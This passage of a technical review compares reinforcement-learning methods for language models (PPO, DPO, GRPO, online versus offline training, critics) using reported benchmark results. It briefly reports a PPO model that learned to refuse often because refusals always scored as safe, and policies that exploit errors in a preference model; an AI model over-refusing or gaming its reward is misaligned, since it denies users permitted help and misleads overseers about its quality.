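Clipping was also important in other experiments that make several updates from each batch. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), removing it from GRPO made the gradient about 200 times as large and changed its direction by 51 degrees on average. With clipping, the gradient was about the same size as one from fresh responses but still pointed 47 degrees away from it, so clipping did not fully correct for old data.

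*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) varied the number of updates per batch by splitting each batch into two, four or eight parts. Even with two parts, stable training required clipping. The experiments used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. The chosen subnetworks can change between generation and training, so stable training also required reusing the original choices during the updates.

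The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, since Ahmadian and colleagues also made two updates per batch and found clipping unnecessary. Their models used all their weights for every token and wrote short chat replies. A mixture-of-experts model's probabilities can jump in an additional way, and a long chain of reasoning has many more tokens where a large ratio can occur.

Methods without PPO's ratio can also protect training against old data. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) replaces the ratio and clipping with a gate that filters out some updates using the likelihood of the whole response. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, training stayed stable with 8 and 16 updates per batch. With 16, the gate alone gave better results than clipping. The researchers expect the gate to fail with enough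 updates per batch.

A team that makes one update per batch can remove clipping and see no difference, but if it later splits its batches to save time, training without clipping could collapse. Ahmadian and colleagues' result on bootstrapping is similarly limited, because it comes from replies of a few dozen tokens with a single score at the end.

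## Head-to-head tests of PPO and DPO on the same data

Two studies from 2024 trained models with PPO and DPO on the same preference labels. PPO usually scored higher. Its lead was smallest on general benchmarks, at less than a point, and largest in a programming contest, where DPO solved no problems. The size of the lead depended partly on how carefully the experimenters tuned each method.

### How tuning changed PPO

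Xu and colleagues, whose theorem concerns bad solutions that DPO can reach and PPO cannot, also asked why PPO had done poorly on academic benchmarks. They trained CodeLlama-34B, a 34-billion-parameter programming model, on APPS, a set of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They also trained it on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. For dialogue they trained Llama-2-7B on HH and scored its replies with a reward model that had no part in the training. Each PPO row in the table adds one change to the row above:

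| Training | APPS introductory (%) | APPS competition (%) | CodeContests (%) | HH reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 | 0.532 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.706 |
| With advantage normalization | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 | 0.716 |
| With large batches | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference model | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 | 0.718 |

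The APPS columns show the share of problems that the model solved at least once in five attempts. For CodeContests it had 1,000 attempts.

The first version of PPO more than halved the model's score on introductory problems. Advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, restored nearly all of the lost score. Larger batches probably help because correct programs are rare. If one program in 50 is correct, a batch of 64 contains about one correct program, and a batch of 512, the size used in the final runs, contains about ten.

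The last change slowly moves the reference model toward the current policy, so the KL penalty no longer holds the policy close to its starting point. Lowering β is a simpler way to loosen the penalty, but with a 13-billion-parameter model it reduced the average APPS score from 15.1% at β = 0.1 to 14.1% at 0.05 and 13.0% with no penalty.

Iterative DPO scored 34.2% on the introductory problems with the same 34-billion-parameter model. The first version of PPO scored 16 points lower, while PPO with all three changes scored 10 points higher.

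The three changes made much less difference for dialogue. On HH, the first version of PPO already had a reward of 0.706, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO, and the changes together added only 0.012.

### Dialogue and programming

GPT-4 compared the tuned PPO model's replies with the DPO model's on 100 HH prompts. It judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. That is weak evidence by itself, since 72 tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. Human raters also favored PPO, by 45 to 29, although they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36 to 28 with GPT-4 as the judge and 38 to 33 with human raters.

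The gaps on CodeContests are far too large to be chance. For the main comparison the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten for the hidden tests:

| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2 |
| DPO | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2 |
| PPO | 22.4 |

PPO scored higher than AlphaCode, a larger model that had held the record at 16.4%. DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and after one pass through them the model was writing meaningless fragments of code. The starting model could solve 15% of the problems, so DPO destroyed a skill the model already had.

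On APPS, PPO's benefit grew with model size. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, it changed the score on introductory problems by −0.6 points at 7 billion parameters, +2.7 at 13 billion and +5.8 at 34 billion. Iterative DPO lowered the score at all three sizes. Xu and colleagues stress that its preference labels were nearly perfect, because they came from running the tests.

But the pairs were unusual in that, when all five programs the starting model wrote for a problem failed, a correct solution from the dataset replaced the preferred response. On hard problems, then, most pairs compared a program from the dataset with one of the model's own. DPO can fit such pairs partly by learning which style of code comes from which source, without learning what makes a program correct. PPO did not use the dataset's solutions during this stage and trained the model only on the test results of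 its own programs.

### Safety labels and filtered data

SafeRLHF is a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues merged the labels by preferring the more helpful answer when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. On Llama-2-7B, four rounds of iterative DPO produced safe answers 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO, but did not make the model more helpful. Iterative DPO scored −2.96 for helpfulness and PPO scored +1.69, where zero is the score of a model released by the dataset's creators.

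The result for ordinary DPO in the same comparison, 95.8% safe with a helpfulness of −2.86, is identical to that of a DPO model trained on heavily filtered pairs. The appendix gives PPO's results with the same filters:

| Training pairs | PPO helpfulness | PPO safe (%) | DPO helpfulness | DPO safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.69 | 99.5 | −1.62 | 71.8 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 5.88 | 92.6 | 2.46 | 80.8 |
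| Also without pairs of two safe answers | −8.04 | 94.9 | −2.86 | 95.8 |

PPO was clearly better with the first two sets of pairs, and DPO was better on both measures with the third. After both filters, every pair had one safe and one unsafe answer, so the reward model learned only about safety. The PPO model then often refused to answer, since a refusal is always safe. PPO had thoroughly optimized a poor reward, while the DPO model stayed closer to ordinary behavior.

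The starting models also differed. DPO started from a model already trained to imitate the dataset's safe answers, but the PPO run on all pairs did not. When PPO started from such a model too, it reached a helpfulness of 4.47 with 99.6% of answers safe, so the difference had put PPO at a disadvantage.

### Five datasets and eleven benchmarks

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested the two methods on general abilities. They began with Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, and trained it on five preference datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, and PPO generated its responses to the same prompts. Eleven benchmarks, grouped into six categories, gave an average score for each model:

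| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

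The starting model averaged 56.8, with 45.1 in coding and 56.6 in truthfulness. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.7 points overall. The lead was statistically significant but still small compared with the noise. The study lists PPO on UltraFeedback twice with the same setup, at 62.2 and 61.7, so repeating a run can apparently move the average by half a point.

PPO's largest lead was in coding, at 2.9 points. More than half of that lead arose because DPO made the model worse at coding on three of the five datasets, while PPO improved it slightly on all five. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred some toxic replies. Training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods produced about equally safe models.

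PPO scored 2.5 points lower than DPO on truthfulness on average, mostly because it trailed by eight points on Nectar. It led by 2.2 points on UltraFeedback. The category averages are therefore weak predictors of results on a new dataset.

Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to work through a math problem step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of doing so. This may account for PPO's 1.3-point lead in reasoning. During PPO training, the model generates its own responses, so it can produce step-by-step solutions by chance and be rewarded for them. DPO trains on such solutions only if the dataset contains them.

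### Data against algorithm

The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The two Chatbot Arena datasets had the lowest averages because of their safety scores. Without them, the range narrows to 4.8 points, which is still about seven times PPO's average lead over DPO. Larger datasets were not necessarily better. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, did as well as HH, with 158,530. The best results came from UltraFeedback, in which a language model rates each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

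*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, summarizes the study as an 8% improvement from better data against 2.5% from PPO. Those are the largest gains in individual categories, with the data gain in instruction following and truthfulness and the PPO gain in math. Average scores give a fairer comparison. Lambert, who worked on the study, reports them in *RLHF roundup*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. DPO on HH raised the starting model's average by 1.3 points, replacing HH with UltraFeedback added 2.9, and replacing DPO with PPO added another 1.2.

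The survey also concludes that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. The study's results suggest otherwise, since PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, was tied for its largest. Better data and PPO both helped, and combining them helped more than either alone.

Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO can also use a reward model larger than the policy and train on prompts without labeled responses. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8. But with that reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% before PPO to 62%. Adding math and coding prompts to the general mix didn't raise the overall average, so these options help mainly when a developer is targeting one skill.

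The lead may not carry over to newer models. On Llama 3 8B, the reported scores are 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO, although according to the accompanying text DPO performed better. Lambert writes that PPO had been less successful on other base models than on Llama 2. He had also heard privately from people in the industry that PPO beats DPO by well over 5% on average, but they didn't say on which benchmarks.

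### Later comparisons

*Tulu 3* (2024), a later project at the same institute, got a different result. It compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using the same prompts for both and eight combinations of PPO settings. PPO's average score was similar to DPO's or slightly lower. The developers trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and expected that more tuning could raise PPO's score.

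An earlier set of runs from the same project, all on UltraFeedback, shows how much settings can matter. The starting model scored 55.7, ordinary DPO 55.2, and PPO 54.5 or 55.5 depending on β. A variant of DPO that divides each response's log ratio by its length scored anywhere from 46.8 to 57.3 across six settings. That range was more than ten times the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. The variant's best score also had an advantage because it was the best of six tries, while PPO had two.

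PPO did better than iterative DPO on math with verifiable rewards in experiments by Xiong and colleagues, but most of its lead came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where PPO scored 39.3% and iterative DPO 31.2%. Iterative DPO was 0.2 points ahead on OlympiadBench.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had run a similar test on the same Qwen model a few months earlier. The accompanying release, RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, lists averages over five benchmarks of 51.8% for PPO and 47.0% for iterative DPO. The biggest difference was on the AIME 2024 competition, which has only 30 problems; PPO solved 13 and iterative DPO solved eight. Without AIME, PPO's lead falls from 4.8 points to 1.9. Iterative DPO also reached 51.8% when started from a model with some supervised math training, but there was no PPO run from that starting point. The two tests share researchers and many training problems, so together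 they amount to little more than one replication.

### The case for DPO

PPO scores slightly higher than DPO but takes much longer to train. Ivison and colleagues needed three days to train a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO, after spending about ten hours training the reward model. DPO took nine hours. In the *Tulu 3* comparison, PPO ran for 28 hours on two machines and DPO for four hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. A team with fixed computing resources could therefore run DPO on nine or more datasets in the time PPO needs for one. Since moving from HH to UltraFeedback improved results more than twice as much as moving from DPO to PPO, searching for better data looks like a better use of that time.

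This argument is strongest early in a project. Once a team has found its best dataset, more DPO runs help little, and switching to PPO may be the only remaining way to improve the model. The argument also depends on better preference data being available and cheap, which is more plausible for general chat than for a specialized skill.

PPO can be trained faster, but with some loss of quality. Ivison and colleagues found that generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time in their experiments. When they generated 512 responses at a time instead of 64, training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost exactly DPO's score on the same data.

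A second complaint is that the experimenters put more effort into PPO than into DPO. For the main results, Xu and colleagues ran DPO at a single learning rate and searched only over batch sizes. In a separate test, three values of β gave similar results. They made three rounds of improvements to PPO and chose its best checkpoint using validation data. They also trained PPO for up to 16 passes over the prompts, while DPO got one or two passes.

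The learning rate is especially suspect. Ivison and colleagues tried three rates for DPO and chose one that was half of Xu's. For the length-normalized DPO in *Tulu 3*, cutting the rate to a fifth raised the average score from 53.4 to 56.1, and training for one pass instead of three raised it to 57.3. A lower rate might have kept the CodeContests model from collapsing, but nobody has shown that it would also have let DPO catch up with PPO. Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly, trying several values of β for each, and found a much smaller gap. They also used different tasks, so the more even tuning may not be the reason.

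The third objection is to the phrase "same data". Both methods used the same labeled pairs, but PPO also learned from tens of thousands of new responses that the policy generated and the reward model scored, as Ivison and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The test is still fair for a developer who is short of human labels, because PPO gets more out of them. For a developer who is short of computing power, a fair test would compare PPO with a version of DPO that can use as much compute to generate and score new pairs.

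### Two differences at once

Replacing DPO with PPO changes the loss and the source of the responses together. The possible combinations are:

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's loss | DPO | Iterative DPO |
| PPO's loss | Not tested | PPO |

Ivison and colleagues tested only DPO and PPO, which differ on both factors in the table, so their results can't separate the two effects. When they used larger batches, later updates in each batch used slightly outdated responses, and the score fell by 0.6 points. This hints that fresh responses matter, but the drop was barely more than the difference between their two runs of the same setup.

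Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO, with different results on different tasks. On HH, iterative DPO closed about 60% of the reward gap between DPO and PPO, so newer responses seem to account for much of PPO's lead there. On CodeContests, iterative DPO remained far below the starting model, so newer responses alone were not enough. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of newer responses, because PPO's were newer still and the two methods also differed in settings and amount of training.

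Another of their experiments shows that DPO performs worse when the data don't resemble what the model would write. On APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO averaged 12.8% when it started from a model fine-tuned on similar programs and 0.24% when it started from the plain pretrained model. PPO averaged 15.1% and 13.8% from the same two starting points. The pretrained model could evidently learn the task, so its lower skill can't explain DPO's drop. PPO avoided the mismatch by training on the model's own responses, but any other online method would too, including ones with no critic and no clipping. To measure how much of PPO's lead comes from fresh responses, an experiment has to keep the loss fixed and vary only the point at which the model generates them.

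## Experiments that vary how fresh the training responses are

Fresh responses seem to explain much of PPO's lead over DPO. When experimenters keep the loss fixed and change only the source of the responses, training on newly generated ones usually gives better results. The responses don't have to come from the latest policy, though, and training on them with DPO's loss works about as well as with a policy gradient.

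### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies online and offline with the same loss, that of IPO, a method closely related to DPO. IPO's squared-error loss reaches zero at a set gap between the two log ratios (5 at β = 0.1), whereas DPO's loss has no such target. The offline policies learned from a fixed dataset of pairs, while the online policies learned from pairs they had just written, labeled by a separate preference model. That model was trained on the same fixed dataset, so the online runs used no extra human labels.

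An 11-billion-parameter model provided the preference judgments instead of people. It relabeled the response pairs in four datasets (Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena, and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH) and later evaluated the trained policies, most of which had 770 million parameters.

In both online and offline training, the policy's win rate rises and then falls as it moves away from the starting model, because it begins to exploit errors in the preference model or quirks of the dataset. A comparison at a single checkpoint could measure one method at its peak and the other well past it. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted the win rate of every checkpoint against its KL divergence from the starting model. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best checkpoints beat the best offline ones on all four datasets. The gaps were largest for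 summaries and helpfulness.

Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the difference. The offline results combined several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used one set of hyperparameters, which earlier work had tuned on the summaries. But comparing the runs at equal KL divergence doesn't account for the extra compute the online runs needed to generate and label responses.

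The gap also appears in larger models. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compares online and offline training with two losses on Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and online training won all four comparisons. With one of the losses, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to chat prompts, was 85.5% online and 81.0% offline.

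### Testing other explanations

An online run produces many responses that no fixed dataset contains, so it may do better than offline training simply because it covers more of the response space. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on the pairs in their original order repeated the online run. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, even though the responses and labels were the same as in the online run. A little shuffling did no harm. Apparently a pair is most useful while the policy is still likely to write similar responses.

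Coverage still explains part of the gap. The shuffled pairs worked nearly as well as online training on Chatbot Arena, and also when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response. As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, they came closer to online training on two of three datasets.

Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs in which the final online policy, which had a high win rate, wrote both responses. This barely improved the starting model. Pairing responses from an early and a late online policy gave a larger difference in quality but no better results. The results improved when the starting model wrote at least one of the two responses. Offline pairs therefore need to resemble what the policy writes at the start of training, even when the responses are of high quality.

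The advantage of online training also remained on two of three datasets with the imitation loss, and it shrank only slowly as the policy got larger.

Tang and colleagues also asked whether online training works better because a separate preference model is more accurate than a policy at picking the preferred response from a pair. Their preference models were more accurate, but among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The online policies produced the best responses even though their accuracy on the dataset's pairs was no better than chance.

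Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute a larger role to the separate reward model. They trained a reward model on the fixed pairs, then ran offline DPO with labels that mixed its predicted probabilities with the original labels. Unlike all-or-nothing labels, these give DPO a finite target margin. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the average win rate from 63.3% to 68.0%. Three rounds of iterative DPO reached 72.7%.

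The new labels closed only half of the gap, although Zhang and colleagues call the two results comparable. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the shuffled pairs had labels from the separate preference model, but training on them still worked less well than online training. The separate preference model and the timing of the responses are probably both causes of the online advantage.

### When fresh responses matter most

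Suppose the best answer to the sleep question is a detailed plan that the starting model writes once in 1,000 attempts. A fixed set of 10,000 of its responses would contain about ten such plans. If early training raises the rate to one in 50, 10,000 fresh responses would contain about 200. If the starting model already wrote such plans half the time, fresh responses would add much less.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this idea with rewards based only on length. PPO generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time and trained on them 64 at a time, so the largest batches lasted for four updates. The effect of fresher responses depended on which length earned the reward:

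- **Very short responses.** The starting model rarely wrote these. Fresher responses made PPO learn faster and reach a higher reward.
- **Responses of average length.** The starting model already wrote these often. Freshness made almost no difference.
- **Very short responses, with preference pairs that were also mostly short.** The reward model now learned mainly from text unlike the starting model's. Fresher responses helped PPO most in this case.

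REINFORCE and a weighted form of imitation also did better with fresher responses in experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on a realistic set of instructions.

Reusing responses several times hurt performance less than training on old ones. PPO did as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to the way it limits updates from old responses. Imitating the best of several responses worked better with a second pass but got worse with many more.

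The same condition determined whether lowering the probability of bad responses helped. With a fixed dataset, DPO clearly beat imitation of the preferred responses when the reward favored very short text, and the two were about equal when the reward favored average length. DPO on fresh responses beat both offline DPO and PPO in the two harder cases. These rewards are much simpler than human preferences, but the experiments suggest why studies disagree about online training. Online training has little to improve when a task mostly requires the model to do more of what it already does well.

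### Refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 updates

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that generates responses receives the latest weights. In offline training it keeps its original weights, and in fully online training it receives the latest ones after every update. They call everything in between semi-online.

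They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate models for math and chat. An automatic checker scored the math answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses. Both AlpacaEval (in a version that corrects for length) and Arena-Hard measure chat quality, here with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
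|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO got just over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 but only a quarter on AlpacaEval. Its training responses came from the starting model and were labeled by the same checker or reward model as in the online runs, so the separate judge can't explain the difference.

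Semi-online DPO recovered nearly all of the remaining gain. On math, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update, with differences within the noise. Chat training became unstable when refreshed every 100 updates, but it used only 1,000 prompts, and a full pass through them took just 32 updates. The low Arena-Hard score with a refresh every 10 updates may be due to the judge, because an older version of GPT-4 gave that model nearly the same score as the fully online one (59.4% and 60.1%).

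The runs may have differed in more than freshness. In some, the reference model also changed whenever the generating model did, which loosens the KL penalty. Changing the reference model had a large effect in online math training, where response length was more likely to collapse if the reference model stayed fixed.

Semi-online training is also cheaper to organize. Between refreshes, separate machines can generate all the responses in parallel without waiting for the training machines.

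### Older responses in asynchronous training

In ordinary online training, each batch waits for its slowest response. Lambert notes that this is a common problem with reasoning models, because some answers take far longer than others. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating responses and updating the policy at the same time. The policy then learns from responses that an earlier version generated.

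In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how training on older responses affects performance. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and varied the gap between rounds of response generation from 1 to 64 updates. Each run had 256 updates, so runs with the longest gap had only four rounds. PPO did about equally well with new responses every update or every two updates, and worse with longer gaps. However, all the PPO runs followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so older responses slowed PPO's progress but did not lower its win rate at a given KL divergence. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, fully offline training generally gave lower win rates than online training at the same KL divergence.

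The effect of using older responses also depended on the loss. PPO performed best with completely fresh responses, but both PPO and RLOO got much worse as the responses aged. Online DPO lost the least performance and was the only method to learn much when responses were refreshed every 64 updates. Imitating the better of two responses was less robust, so Noukhovitch and colleagues suspect that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

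Larger policies lost less performance when trained on older responses. At 2.8 billion parameters, online DPO with responses refreshed every 64 updates came close to the best result. Using a larger reward model did not have the same benefit.

Asynchronous training can keep the responses only one update old. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way with online DPO. The model matched ordinary online training's 57.2% win rate against human-written answers and took 38% less time to train. On grade-school math with a 1-billion-parameter model, asynchronous training reached 52.6% in 129 minutes, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes for ordinary online training.

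Policy-gradient methods also tolerate small delays. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training when the generating model received new weights every one to four updates. With much older responses, REINFORCE and GRPO can become very noisy. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this to the probability ratios that correct for old data. If 99 rollouts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the last one dominates the update, and by the standard formula the batch is only as informative as about four equally weighted rollouts. Their method lowers the learning rate when this effective number of rollouts falls, and it uses a baseline designed for old data. It needs no critic, and it stayed stable on math and general reasoning tasks with responses up to 128 updates old.

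Some researchers see old responses as an advantage, because a policy can learn from each one more than once. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a simple method that learns from old responses and matched or beat GRPO on competition math and code with fewer samples. These results suggest that not every update needs responses from the current policy. How old the responses can be depends on the loss, the size of the model and how much each update changes the model.

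### The case for fixed data

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) give the best evidence that a fixed dataset can be enough. On instruction following with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from offline training. Offline training matched online training after they made two changes to it. They replaced the reference model with the previous version of the policy every few updates, and they excluded tokens from the update if their probability had changed too much. On math, a similarly modified version of GRPO needed new responses up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

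Liu and colleagues derive these changes from prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. They describe standard online training as updating the reference model and standard offline training as leaving it fixed, so some of the original gap may have come from offline training's tighter KL penalty rather than from old responses.

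They also expect the changes to work only with datasets whose responses are fairly likely under the starting model, which is similar to what Tang and colleagues found when they varied who wrote the pairs. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes how to collect such data for research agents, whose long episodes make online training expensive. The starting model attempts each task several times, a stronger model grades the attempts, and DPO trains on about 21,000 pairs made from the two best and two worst attempts at each task.

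A few rounds of new responses may also be enough. *BPO* (2024) proposes a version of DPO that keeps the policy close to whichever model generated the latest responses. With only two rounds of data collection, this version clearly beat offline DPO and at least matched DPO trained on fresh responses in both tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, iterative DPO reached 61.8% after two rounds, slightly behind offline DPO, and pulled ahead only in the third. Each round used a third of the prompts, so iterative DPO had trained on less data than offline DPO after two rounds.

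The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that stronger models can supply answers that the learner would never find, whereas online preference training can use only what the learner itself produces. Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model offline on responses from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. DPO improved the model much more than imitation did. It also made the preferred responses more likely, which DPO often fails to do.

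This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from training on pairs generated by a better policy. But the Mistral model had already learned to imitate GPT-3.5, so responses from these models were probably fairly similar to its own. Tajwar and colleagues also did not compare offline and online training on this data, so the result does not show that stronger models' responses can replace fresh ones.

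Fixed data is safer when the labels are poor. Zhang and colleagues flipped the preferences in their dataset at random. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still beat ordinary offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. Iterative DPO picks its pairs with a reward model, so errors in that model affect every round of training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) similarly warns that when a small model provides the labels, online training may give worse results than offline training unless the labeling model keeps learning as the policy changes.

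### DPO's loss on fresh responses

If fresh responses are what matter, a team might not need a policy gradient to learn from them, and Lanchantin and colleagues' results support this. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on all three math tests. On chat, DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval with both judges. On Arena-Hard, GRPO led by 3.9 points with GPT-4o as the judge, and DPO led by 5.1 with the older judge.

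The experiments used a simplified version of GRPO that updated only on fresh responses, had no probability ratio, and subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In effect, they compared DPO with REINFORCE using a group baseline, and they did not include PPO.

Direct comparisons of online DPO and PPO are less consistent. Noukhovitch and colleagues found PPO slightly better at summarization when every response was fresh. On grade-school math, their online DPO model scored 52.2%, compared with 50.3% for a PPO model trained by another group. Liu and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that online DPO closes much but not all of the gap with PPO.

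The hardest result to reconcile with this is Xu and colleagues' finding that iterative DPO made their models worse at programming. But in many of their APPS pairs for hard problems, only the rejected program was fresh, and the preferred one came from the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided such pairs by skipping any problem that the policy failed on every attempt.

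## Experiments comparing a critic with group averages

PPO with a well-trained critic usually outperforms GRPO, which uses a group average instead, when each update uses few rollouts, especially on long tasks. With larger batches, GRPO matches PPO and sometimes outperforms it. This pattern became clear only in 2026, because most earlier comparisons used a faulty critic or a single batch size.

### Why developers dropped critics

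DeepSeek-R1, a model released in early 2025, learned to write long chains of reasoning through GRPO, which doesn't use a critic. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers then largely abandoned critics to save memory and simplify their code, and because they considered critics' predictions unreliable.

Ordinary PPO failed badly on long reasoning in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition math. The model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. It scored 5.6% on AIME, a US high-school competition, while the same model trained with GRPO scored 35.8%.

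A good critic could still lower its prediction at the one wrong step in a long solution, which a group average cannot do. For this reason, *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, argues that critic-based methods can reach better performance if developers can train the critic properly. Another argument, a theoretical one, is that group averages assign credit better than they appear to. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under a continuous approximation of token sampling, gradients flowing back through the attention layers carry some information about which earlier tokens mattered.

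### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues traced PPO's collapse to two faults, the first of which was how the critic was initialized. Developers commonly start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only finished text and tends to give unfinished text low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a response gets longer, regardless of its quality.

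Suppose the critic's prediction wrongly rises by 0.01 at every token. At λ = 0.95, this inflates the advantage of a token far from the end by 0.01 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.2, but that of a token with only five rises left by 0.045. Training then favors early tokens over late ones, and the responses get shorter.

Yuan and colleagues fixed this by pretraining the critic. They froze the policy, generated responses and trained the critic to predict the rewards those responses received. The critic's error fell quickly at first, as it learned the usual range of rewards. The error then fell slowly, which they interpret as the critic learning which tokens lead to better results. Pretraining for 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150.

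The second fault was using λ = 0.95 for the critic's own training target. In a long response, the critic then learns mostly from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They argue that the critic can average out noisy targets, whereas noise does more damage to policy updates. They call PPO with both repairs value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the AIME scores were:

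| Training | AIME (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

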